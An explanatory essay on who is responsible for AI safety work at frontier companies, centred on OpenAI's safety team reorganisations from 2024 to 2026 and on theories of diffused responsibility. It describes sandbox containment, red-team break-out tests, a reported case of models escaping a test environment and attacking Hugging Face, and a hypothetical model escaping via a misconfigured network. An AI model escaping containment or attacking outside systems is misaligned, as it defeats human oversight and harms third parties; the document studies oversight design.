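# When AI safety is every team's job: who is responsible?

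## What it can mean to call safety everyone's job

Managers in many industries tell staff that "safety is everyone's job", meaning that preventing harm is part of every job and not only the work of a specialist department. At companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, the phrase also describes a way of organising work. Several of these companies have broken up or reorganised teams that worked mainly on safety, and have given much of that work to the people who build models and products. Critics object that no one is responsible for a duty that everyone shares. Much of the disagreement is about what the safety work is and what it means to be responsible for it.

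### The work

Safety work at a frontier company has five main parts, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has publicly described its procedure for each.

The company has to find out what a new model could help someone do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers look for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each area has thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for instance, if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Testers run automated tests before each major release, and experts follow up with slower studies, sometimes in a laboratory, if the results warrant them. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools, because a determined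 attacker would try to obtain roughly the same thing. Even then, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Other engineers work on the model's behaviour. They filter hazardous material out of its training data, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and expose it to "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to get round its refusals) so that it learns to resist them. They also try to remove misbehaviour that no user asked for, such as lying to the user or trying to escape from the computer system that contains it.

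While a model is being trained or tested, engineers keep it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with limited access to files, passwords and networks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers. The sandbox restricts what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test whether the barriers hold.

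Once employees or customers are using a model, automated monitors and human reviewers look for misuse, block offending accounts and examine what the model did when it acted on its own. Other sources of warnings in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, include employees, users, regulators and the press.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's staff put the test results in one report and the planned safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. By late 2026 the company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own employees, and another before its release to the public.

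Few people could do all of this. Someone who can measure a model's knowledge of pathogens may not know how to configure a firewall, and refusal training changes the model that the research team is trying to improve. A company therefore has to decide which team should do each piece of work.

### Three ways of staffing it

One arrangement is a separate safety team, whose main work is safety and which has its own head and reporting line. OpenAI (2025) listed several in an update for that February's AI summit in Paris. Its preparedness team forecast and measured catastrophic risks, its safety and alignment research teams worked on making models reliable and obedient to human intent, and its platform safety teams wrote and enforced usage policies. (The company has since reorganised. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a report that the preparedness team no longer exists, which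 the company disputes.) Separate teams differ in how much power they have. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company's safety policy allows its separate risk teams to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions. Other separate teams can only advise.

Embedded safety specialists work inside the teams that build models and products. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the usual reason for this during a reorganisation in July 2026, when he said he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Embedding doesn't settle whom the specialist reports to. She may still report to a head of safety elsewhere in the company, but if she reports to the product manager, her boss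 is the person whose launch she may need to delay.

The last possibility is that every engineer does the safety work that comes with their own job. Whoever builds a test environment checks that it is sealed, and whoever assembles training data screens it. The company supplies rules and tools. For example, OpenAI's security controls require more than one person to approve a change to critical infrastructure.

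Real companies mix these. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported from a job listing that OpenAI's head of preparedness would belong to the company's Safety Systems organisation but work across research, policy and product teams, building threat models, running tests and setting risk thresholds. A manager could truthfully say "safety is everyone's job" whether the company had no safety specialists or hundreds of them spread across its product groups.

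### Four things the slogan runs together

Knowing who does the work does not settle who is obliged to do it, who may halt it or who will have to explain it afterwards. People who call safety everyone's job can be referring to any of these.

In its mildest sense, calling safety everyone's job means that each employee has a duty to work carefully and report dangers. Everyone can hold this duty at once without reducing anyone else's. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies may sign as a way of complying with EU law, treats it as a matter of culture. In the Code's safety chapter, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, signatories promise to promote a healthy attitude to risk, signs of which include staff who feel comfortable raising concerns and know the channels for doing so. OpenAI's version is slightly weaker, because its Preparedness Framework allows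 any employee to raise concerns about a breach, and commits the company to investigate, but doesn't oblige employees to report.

Task ownership is the assignment of a piece of safety work to a particular person or team, as when one engineer has to read a certain log every morning. It is not so easy to share, because two people who share a task have to settle who does it on a given day. Under the Code of Practice, executives who run research or product development take on the risks that their own business creates, and pass parts of the work down to operational managers. A different executive, with no stake in research or product, supports and monitors them.

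Authority to stop is the recognised power to halt a training run, a test or a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a commitment to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Even with that commitment, somebody needs the power to decide that this has happened and to stop the run. A company might let any engineer pause a test, since a pause is easy to undo, but leave decisions about release to its chief executive.

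Answerability means having to explain a decision afterwards and bear its consequences. A company can name the answerable person in advance, or leave an investigator to work out who it is after something has gone wrong.

A company can share some safety responsibilities widely and give others to a few people, as OpenAI's 2025 framework does. Any employee can raise a concern. The Safety Advisory Group is responsible for assessing a model's remaining risk, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept that risk and release the model. He can do so without the group's participation, so the group cannot hold up a decision by delaying. A board committee can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them. Safety is therefore everyone's job in the sense that anyone can report a danger, but one person has the authority to release a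 model and most of the accountability for doing so.

Some combinations are plainly worse than others, such as making a manager answer for a launch she has no power to delay, or putting experts in charge of testing but giving them no way to act on what they find.

### Eight teams and one log

To illustrate the differences, suppose an AI company is testing how well a new model can hack. The test environment is supposed to be cut off from the internet so that the model's actions stay inside it. But a configuration mistake has left it connected, and many entries in the network log show this.

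Eight teams can open that log. The evaluation team wrote the tests, the infrastructure team built the environment, the network team runs the firewall and the security team guards the company's systems. The training team is waiting for the results and the product team will ship the model. The finance team uses the log to work out computing costs, and a data team stores it. No manager has told any of them to check the log for outside connections.

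Suppose every employee has signed a pledge to take care and report dangers. All eight teams then have a duty, and anyone who notices the connection and keeps quiet has broken the pledge, but nobody has the task of looking for it. The company could also let every engineer on the eight teams halt the test. The log might still go unread, because that power doesn't help until someone knows of a reason to use it. Or the company could warn the head of evaluations that she will be held accountable for any escape, which gives her a strong motive to have the log checked, provided she knows it exists. If the company instead assigns the check to one network engineer, someone reads the log every morning. But when he finds the connection on Saturday, he may spend hours looking for a manager with the authority to halt the test.

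### Two senses of diffusion of responsibility

Critics often say the slogan causes diffusion of responsibility, a term with two senses. The unread log could be an example of either.

Diffusion of responsibility, in the psychological sense, means that each person feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. Psychologists know the idea best from experiments on bystanders in emergencies. *Diffusion of Responsibility*, a reference page by the consultancy The Decision Lab, describes three stages. A person notices that something needs attention, looks to others for cues, and then reasons that someone else is better suited to deal with it. An analyst on the finance team who sees a strange address in the log may well assume that the security team already knows.

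In the organisational sense, nobody can identify a person who answers for the outcome, whatever the people involved may have felt. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* (2026), an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, gives examples of how organisations answer when asked who manages their AI risks, such as "We have a committee" or "IT says it's fine". Each answer is reasonable by itself, but together they can leave no one with clear ownership of the risk.

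The organisational kind can occur even among people who feel a strong sense of duty. Suppose a network engineer notices the connection and posts a warning that all eight teams can read. A security engineer, equally alarmed, files a ticket and follows up twice. Neither of them can halt the test, and the ticket is in a queue that no team owns. The test continues and the model gets out. Nobody felt less obliged because others were present, but no one had the job of closing the connection.

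Thompson's account of causes helps to explain why the investigator gets stuck. On the standard test, a person's failure to act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without that failure. If any one of the eight teams could have had the connection closed, every team's failure passes, so the test gives no way to choose among them. Thompson argues that choosing usually requires a judgement about what people had reason to expect of each person. An executive who neglected a duty may rightly take more of the blame for a disaster than the workers on the spot, even if he contributed less to it. If the company assigned the check, people had reason to expect somebody in particular to do it. Otherwise, the investigator has to look higher up, for whoever had the knowledge and the power to assign the check and failed to. Thompson would hold such people responsible for the faulty design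 of the organisation, even if they played no direct part in the accident.

Positive acts raise another difficulty. The manager who approved the test might say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organisation, where one manager can easily replace another. Thompson objects that the same excuse would also clear the replacement, and anyone who could have replaced them, leaving no one responsible.

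The psychological kind can also occur alone. If the company names one engineer as owner of the log, the other seven teams may stop looking, assuming she has seen whatever there is to see. If she misses the connection, everyone will still know who has to explain. Reminding staff that safety is everyone's job might help in that case by making the seven teams look again, but it would not help with the ticket in the queue that no one owns.

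### The dispute

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) sets out two positions. Companies that had dispersed their safety teams argued that the work should go on throughout the company instead of in a silo. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work the resources it needs and a say in decisions. Defenders of dispersal add that a safety team brought in late finds problems that other people's decisions have already built in, and that having such a team lets every other engineer ignore safety. For critics, the pressing question, raised in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, is who inside the company has the power to say that a model has gone too far. A third view gives everyone a general duty and also names owners for particular tasks and decisions.

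The defenders want all eight teams to read the log as though it were their own. The critics want a ninth team whose whole job is to read such logs. On the third view, all eight teams should report what they happen to see, but one named person must check the log and is accountable if it goes unchecked.

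## What AI companies have said and how they reorganised safety work

When OpenAI disbanded its long-term safety team in May 2024, Axios noted that Google and Meta had also dispersed the members and work of their safety and responsibility teams. All three companies defended the changes as a way to spread safety work through the company. OpenAI's case is well documented because former employees have spoken publicly and reporters have obtained an internal memo. Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams and put its remaining safety teams under a research executive. In August 2026, it denied a report that it had disbanded a fourth.

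### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue their users' goals, and superalignment usually means keeping the most advanced future systems from acting against their creators. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the company promised the team 20% of its computing power. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported later that month that OpenAI had then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its wider research work. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

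OpenAI also announced a Safety and Security Committee that month. The committee had 90 days to prepare recommendations for the full board, and the company promised to publish an update on those it adopted. A committee that advises a board can supervise safety research but does not carry it out, so it did not replace the team.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work) and that only about 16 remained. He didn't think anyone had coordinated the departures, and described "people sort of individually giving up". This is a former employee's estimate, made from outside the company, and it covers more people than the Superalignment team. But if he was roughly right, OpenAI had only about half of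 these specialists left to spread through its research groups.

In July 2024 OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry as head of its Preparedness team and gave him a job focused on AI reasoning. The company had created the team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks, and the team continued after his reassignment. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still work on core AI safety in his new role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

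A third team, AGI Readiness, closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Superalignment also closed as its leaders left. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether the company closed the team because nobody was left to run it or the leaders resigned because the company had stopped backing them. Leike's complaint fits the second explanation.

### Preparedness and Mission Alignment, 2025 to early 2026

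In 2025 several groups at OpenAI shared the preparedness work. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed it, and the chief executive decided on releases. The job listing for a new head of preparedness put the post inside the Safety Systems organisation. So even before the disputes of 2026, the new head would not have run a self-contained department or had the final say on a release.

OpenAI filled the post in February 2026 with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* points out that former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI's safety measures were insufficient. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and said they would make changes across the company together. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm".

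In the same month, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Mission Alignment had a different job from Superalignment, although TNW calls it Superalignment's successor. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Seven people with that job could not replace a research group with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power, so closing their team probably removed less technical safety work than a list of dissolved teams would suggest. Achiam resigned in early July 2026.

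### The merger of July 2026

A few days after Achiam resigned, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. His work covered model alignment, the use of written rules to train models, and the preparedness tests for dangerous abilities.

His departure followed a reorganisation that merged safety with research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and head of alignment. Her new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor to Heidecke.

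Chen gave his reasons in the memo, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes from Wired. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, so it faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In his public statement, he instead stressed that safety staff would be involved in decisions earlier.

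The memo argues for having one person coordinate the safety work but doesn't explain why that person should also run research. The public statement comes closer to explaining this, since a safety team that reports to a research executive may hear about a new model sooner. According to TNW, critics objected that such a team also has less leverage to delay a product than one that reports directly to the top. Chen's two reasons and this objection could both be right, because a team can be consulted earlier and still find it harder to say no.

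The merger changed the reporting line but kept the posts below Glaese. OpenAI still had a head of safety systems, though an interim one, and Engadget noted at the time that it still had a head of preparedness. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

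In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and had given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. The report attracted attention partly because, only weeks before the reported closure, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

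"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets. The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget, which had repeated the claim that the team had been disbanded, corrected its article and apologised. The corrected version, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), adds Engadget's understanding that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro no longer headed it.

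On 18 August, TNW added OpenAI's denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its own report at that point.

The two accounts share many facts. OpenAI still assesses catastrophic risks, and different senior people lead the work on different dangers. Scandinaro gave up his post after about five months and moved within the company to study the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. TNW, whose original article followed the Financial Times, found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

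OpenAI and the Financial Times give different accounts of whether the people who do this work still form a team. Judging by the job listing, they used to have a head of preparedness, who belonged to the organisation run by the head of safety systems. OpenAI says it has removed the head of preparedness post and that the subject leaders now report directly to the head of safety. The Financial Times reports that the subject leaders belong to other teams and that the group that used to bring their findings together has gone. Both accounts could describe the same arrangement if the leaders report to Jain but work day to day in other groups. To tell whether they still form a team, an outsider would need to know who sets the leaders' priorities and whether the testers under them also report to Jain.

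The difference matters for who sees all the risks at once. TNW's original article said that no single team now did. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain does, though she also runs the rest of the company's safety systems. TNW also said that the old team had "owned" the decision on whether a model had reached a critical threshold. That overstates the team's power, at least under the 2025 framework, which left the final decision to the chief executive.

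The company's explanations for the change also differ. According to Engadget's summary of the newspaper report, OpenAI described it as part of a "streamlining process" before the company's expected public share sale, at a time when Altman was asking staff to give up side projects. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Removing a layer of management could serve both purposes. But a company that mainly wanted to become leaner would judge the result by cost and speed, while one that wanted safer models would have to check whether the new arrangement catches more problems.

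### Madry's return

Two months later OpenAI brought back Madry, the first head of its Preparedness team, who had left in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy. On 19 October he announced that he was returning because the world had "entered a different regime of AI progress" and safety had to become a central priority. La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026) reproduces his post and the replies.

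Madry was to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki said he had asked Madry to help with questions about the pace and consequences of AI progress, and how these should influence OpenAI's strategy. Altman wrote that Madry had "accepted our request to come take this on", and mentioned the immense safety and security challenges ahead. Altman's statement could mean that Madry was taking charge of safety, but Pachocki's suggests that he would advise on strategy. Neither Madry nor Pachocki mentioned a formal title, as Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) observed, and neither said that Madry would run the preparedness tests or that Jain would report to him. On that evidence, OpenAI had rehired an experienced person but had not refilled Scandinaro's old post.

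Another specialist, David Robinson, had resigned shortly before, in early October. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being careful enough, and that the industry needed safeguards closer to those of aviation or nuclear power. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

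OpenAI does not seem to have announced a permanent successor to Heidecke in the following weeks. None of the nine posts on its *Safety* news page for 7 October to 9 November 2026 has a title that mentions an appointment. This is weak evidence, because the company might have announced one elsewhere. Madry's return, for example, became public through posts on X.

### Who moved and who stayed in charge

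OpenAI described two different kinds of change as integration. When it closed Superalignment and Mission Alignment, it moved the remaining staff to other teams. In July 2026 it changed whom the safety teams reported to but kept the teams. The August change was the first kind if the Financial Times was right, and the second if OpenAI was. A safety researcher moved to another team may be given other work, and outsiders can't tell from the word "integrated" whether that has happened.

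Weng, Heidecke and then Jain led safety systems, so OpenAI has had a named person in that post even while it was dissolving teams. Posts with a narrower subject did not last as well. Both leaders of Superalignment left, Brundage's resignation ended AGI Readiness, and Achiam's team closed about 16 months after Altman announced it. Madry left the Preparedness team for another job in 2024, and Scandinaro did the same in 2026.

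Some of this turnover has little to do with safety. Twelve executives, including the chief revenue officer, had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, according to a Business Insider count cited by TNW. One person familiar with the company told Axios that the departures were an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. This wider turnover may explain why so many staff with narrow safety roles left, but it does not explain why OpenAI so often closed or divided their posts instead of appointing replacements.

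OpenAI's August statement named Jain and listed the three subjects her research leaders cover, but it did not name those leaders. They may be well known inside the company, where an engineer with a worrying result about pathogens needs to know whom to call. Regulators and the public know only that Jain is at the top of the reporting line and that her appointment was interim in July.

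## The argument that everyone's job becomes no one's job

Critics of these reorganisations often argue that if everyone is responsible for safety, each person can leave it to the others, and nobody has to explain afterwards why it wasn't done. Industrial engineers were discussing a version of this problem in the 1950s, and political theorists later described a related one in government.

### Feigenbaum's warning about quality

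*The History of Quality in Industry* (Kolb and Hoover, 2012) describes how factory managers set up inspection departments as their products became more complicated. Inspectors kept defective goods from customers, but they looked more at the finished product than at the process that produced the defects. American companies kept this system after the Second World War, when they made enough money to rework the defective goods that inspectors found at the end of the line.

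In a book first published in 1951, the American engineer Armand Feigenbaum proposed an alternative that he called total quality control. According to the review article *TQM*, he made quality the responsibility of everyone from top managers to unskilled workers, and of marketing, research, finance and purchasing as well as production. For example, a purchasing clerk who buys cheaper steel can cause a defect that no one on the assembly line could prevent.

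But Feigenbaum also warned that quality, because it is everybody's job, may become nobody's. He concluded that a company needed a specialist quality function as well as a duty shared by all employees. In the AI dispute, defenders of embedded safety work share his view that every department affects the result, while critics repeat his warning.

Factories can measure the effects of neglected quality work more easily than AI companies can measure the effects of neglected safety work. Feigenbaum wanted managers to sort and count the costs of poor quality, which factory managers can do because defects are common and customers return faulty goods. Models seldom escape from tests, so in most months a missed safety check costs an AI company nothing, and its accounts don't show that nobody did the work.

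### From a shared duty to an unread log

The critics' reasoning is clearest in the example of the eight teams, where a test environment is connected to the internet by mistake and no one is assigned to check the network log.

Safety work competes for time with the work managers judge a team on. The evaluation team has to finish its tests by Friday, the infrastructure team has to keep the machines running, and the finance team has to close the month's accounts. Checking the log for outside connections might take an hour a day and usually turn up nothing. That hour can easily go to something else even if no one on the eight teams is careless. Thompson argues that any competent manager should expect this, since strong incentives to finish quickly make staff more likely to compromise on safety.

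A task with no owner tends to lose out to other work. An engineer whose manager will ask on Monday whether he read the log has a reason to read it, but if nobody owns the log, it can go unread without anyone deciding to skip it. Suppose that reading it takes a team one hour a day, and that leaving it unread loses the company four hours a day on average, allowing for the small chance of a disastrous escape. If eight teams share that loss equally, each loses half an hour. A team that reads the log spends an hour to save itself half an hour, although it saves the company four. Teams that consider only their own time will all leave the log unread, even if each knows that the other seven are not reading it.

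Some dangers are also invisible to any single team. The infrastructure team may know that it rebuilt the test environment on Thursday. The network team sees traffic to an unfamiliar address but takes it for a routine software download. The evaluation team knows that the model has hacking tools and almost never refuses a request. None of these facts is alarming alone, and only someone who knew all three would suspect that the model had escaped the test environment. *The AI Bystander Effect*, a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, describes a more everyday case in which a safety team runs the filters on an AI product and a product team watches sales, but neither sees how many sales the company loses when the filters block harmless requests.

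After the escape, an investigator asks each team why it did nothing. The data team stores logs but doesn't read them. Nobody told the network team that a dangerous model was running on those machines. The evaluation team assumed the environment was sealed, because sealing it was the infrastructure team's job. All these answers are true. tianpan.co describes a similar hypothetical conversation about a product that has gradually become less accurate, in which every team can name three others that are more responsible.

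If employees expect that no one will ask them about the log later, they have less reason to spend an hour on it today, so they are more likely to neglect it.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson's problem of many hands explains how there can be almost no one who can answer for a disaster, even when everyone involved has behaved reasonably.

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) is about government, where many officials contribute to each decision. Thompson argued that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the institution as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. In later work, he explains that someone at the top who could not have prevented the harm may be punished unfairly, or may "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. Blaming only the organisation makes its members either all equally guilty or all excused. In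 the log example, that would treat the finance analyst the same as the engineer who misconfigured the environment.

Thompson prefers to ask whether each person helped cause the harm, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. The engineer made an ordinary slip. The head of evaluations trusted a colleague's word that the environment was sealed, and the network engineer didn't know what the model could do. These are minor faults, if they are faults at all, but the escape could do enormous damage. Thompson observes that even after an investigator has given everyone their share of the blame, the total may be small compared with the disaster.

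However, he does not accept ignorance as an excuse when it results from negligence. A manager can be responsible for a slip without having foreseen that particular one, as long as she should have known that slips of that kind were likely. By this standard, whoever scheduled the test to a tight deadline and arranged no check bears some responsibility.

Thompson also shows what an inquiry loses when it avoids naming individuals. The 9/11 Commission deliberately blamed no individuals. Its most prominent diagnosis was a "failure of imagination", and it wrote that "Information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it. Preventing a repetition requires knowing which posts to redesign, whether or not the people who held them deserve punishment.

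Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of computing, applied the idea to software in a 1996 essay. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits it. In the 1996 essay, she considered people accountable when they step forward to answer for harm that was their fault, and feared that computers would create more cases where nobody does, out of confusion or evasion. She found many hands at four levels. No one in a software company is responsible for every development decision. Different groups of engineers write different parts of a program, often using parts that outsiders wrote. The program depends on other programs, and all of them run on hardware that may also be faulty.

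Machine learning adds more stages, as Cooper and colleagues point out. One group may choose the data and define the task, another select the type of model, another train many versions and pick the best, and another monitor it in use. A bias in the data can grow when developers choose among the versions, so no single group's decision explains the result. A company that builds on someone else's model also starts with a component that many people have already worked on.

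Nissenbaum also noticed that people blame the computer. This is especially tempting in the eight-team example, because "the model escaped" is true and mentions no employee. She compared blaming the computer to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which helps cause the death but has no intentions.

It is still usually possible to work out who should answer for a harm. Cooper and colleagues think tracing harms from reused models is a technical challenge that can be overcome. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosophers Braham and van Hees object that it is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is missing "in principle" when several people act together. The critics could more defensibly claim that identifying the right person will be slow and contentious, and that an investigator may give up first.

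### Who makes the argument about AI companies

Few critics of AI companies state the whole argument. Former safety staff have mostly described the competition for time and resources. Jan Leike repeated his complaint about "shiny products" to the Financial Times, according to TNW's August 2026 article on the Preparedness team. Daniel Kokotajlo described specialists individually giving up, which is a loss of people who could do the work. David Robinson's call for safeguards closer to aviation's is about the whole industry, and he could make it whether or not OpenAI had separate safety teams.

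Among reporters, TNW came closest to the full argument. It objected that no single team could see all the risks, and wrote that regulators, journalists and OpenAI's own staff had previously been able to point to a named team after a decision. It also noted that OpenAI had not said who decided, in early August, to slow the release of its next model because of its hacking abilities. TNW acknowledged that someone inside the company could evidently still hold a model back. But outsiders did not know whom to credit for that decision, and they would not know whom to question if the next one were less cautious. OpenAI's denial partly met this objection by naming Saachi Jain.

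Some critics of spreading safety work across teams expect tasks to go undone. A company could satisfy them by giving every task an owner, even if all the owners belonged to product teams. Other critics worry about losing an independent voice, and assigning more tasks would not reassure them, because whoever finds a danger would still work for the person who wants the launch.

When OpenAI merged safety and research in July 2026, the safety teams kept their work, so critics had little cause to complain about tasks going undone. They objected instead to the teams' loss of leverage. A company could also have the opposite problem. If it scattered its safety staff among its product groups but kept three independent reviewers who report to the board, it would still have an independent voice, but three people could not read every log. Some critics, such as those Axios described in 2024, want both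 enough staff to do the work and an independent voice.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Everyone can share a duty while one person is still assigned the task. Every employee at a swimming pool can have a duty to shout if a child is in trouble while one lifeguard has the job of watching the water. The pool becomes more dangerous only if the manager decides that, with everyone looking out, she no longer needs a lifeguard. The critics' argument therefore also has to assume that companies that make safety everyone's duty stop making specific people responsible for it.

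An article in Quality Magazine repeats the warning that "everybody's business can easily become nobody's business" and gives an example of how people can share responsibility without losing track of it. Walt must do his job properly with the process he has been given. If the process cannot meet the requirement, he must alert June, who is responsible for correcting the process. If a defective product gets out, Walt, June and the chief executive share the ultimate responsibility, but an investigator could still ask Walt whether he spoke up and June what she did about it.

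Assigning the log to one network engineer would solve part of the critics' problem in the same way. But his other work would still compete for his time, especially if the log were added to a full job. tianpan.co argues that anyone who holds such a role part-time has every incentive to defer to the team whose schedule they would delay. He would also still see only the log, so someone else would have to be assigned to combine what the network, infrastructure and evaluation teams each know. The argument is therefore a good reason to name owners, including one for combining the teams' knowledge, but it does not show that those owners must form a separate team.

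Critics can reply that the slogan "safety is everyone's job" makes managers less likely to put specific people in charge of safety. The slogan is convenient to say when closing a team, and a manager who believes it may see no need to replace the team. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed, since the company let several narrow safety posts lapse but kept a head of safety systems.

The case for an independent voice rests on conflicts of interest, so it does not depend on whether a company has assigned every task. Thompson's example is the American agency that had to both promote and regulate offshore oil drilling. He argues that promotion would probably have overshadowed regulation even without corruption, and he recommends giving conflicting tasks to different bodies. The same reasoning would apply to a research executive who has to train models faster and also decide whether they are safe. But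 Thompson adds that overseers need to know the organisation well, and that this knowledge tends to come from long experience inside it and from friends there who pass on information. An overseer who knows more may therefore depend more on the people she is supposed to oversee.

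## The reply that a separate safety team lets everyone else ignore safety

Thompson's point that overseers need inside knowledge also helps defenders of embedded safety work, who say that the engineers who build a system have most of that knowledge. They argue that a separate safety team hears about dangers later than those engineers and gives everyone else an excuse to stop looking for them.

### How a safety team could make things worse

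The people who build a system are usually the first to know where it is dangerous. An engineer who gives a model a web browser for a test knows right away that the model can reach websites. A safety team in another department finds out only when she tells them, and she may not realise she should.

A separate team also tends to get involved late. If its job is to examine models before release, it first sees each one after others have chosen the training data, built the tools and promised a release date. Fixing a serious problem at that stage may mean retraining the model, so managers have a strong reason to settle for a smaller fix.

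When a company has a safety team, other staff can conclude that safety is taken care of. Even conscientious staff can think this, because companies divide up work so that most people can ignore most of it. An engineer who never checks the payroll has no obvious reason to check the safety team's work either.

A safety team with no power over releases may also serve mainly to reassure outsiders. The company can mention the team to journalists and regulators, who then worry less even though the company makes the same decisions as before. Such a team could be worse than none, because without it outsiders would know to ask questions.

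In the example of the unread log, suppose the company answers its critics by hiring a ninth team to look after safety. On Thursday the infrastructure team rebuilds the test environment and leaves it connected to the internet. Its engineers used to run a quick check after every rebuild, but they stopped because the safety team now reviews all the environments. On Friday a network engineer notices traffic to a strange address and assumes the safety team has approved it. The safety team's five people are busy testing another model's knowledge of pathogens, and nobody has told them about the rebuild. They plan to read the log in the review before release, three weeks later. Until then the model can use the connection, which the old check might have caught on Thursday.

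### Deming's case against inspection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, made a similar argument about factories. In *Out of the Crisis*, he wrote that inspection comes too late because the quality, "good or bad, is already in the product". DevelopSense's *You Can't Inspect Quality Into a Product* (2025) notes that the passage's best-known line, "You can not inspect quality into a product", is Harold Dodge's, and that Deming credited him. The Deming Institute's *Inspection is too late* quotes Deming's own version from later in the book, which adds that quality "must be built into" the product.

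Deming also thought that inspection departments did harm. In a passage readers excerpted on Goodreads' *Out of the Crisis Quotes*, he complained that quality control departments had "taken the job of quality away from the people that can contribute most", meaning managers, supervisors, purchasers and production workers. Feigenbaum was less worried and kept a place for specialists.

A manager who followed Deming might first ask why anyone could start a hacking test on a machine connected to the internet, rather than which team should read the log. Her engineers could write software that tries to reach the internet before each test and blocks the test if it connects. The company would then not depend on anyone's vigilance on most days.

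But Deming's work supports the idea of building safety in more than it supports the slogan that safety is everyone's job. The last of his 14 principles for managers, which the Deming Institute reproduces, ends with the words "The transformation is everybody's job," but he meant a change in how the whole company is managed. In the tenth, he tells managers to get rid of slogans and exhortations, because most causes of poor quality "belong to the system" and workers cannot fix them. Elsewhere he estimated from experience that 94% of troubles and chances for improvement belonged to the system, which was management's responsibility.

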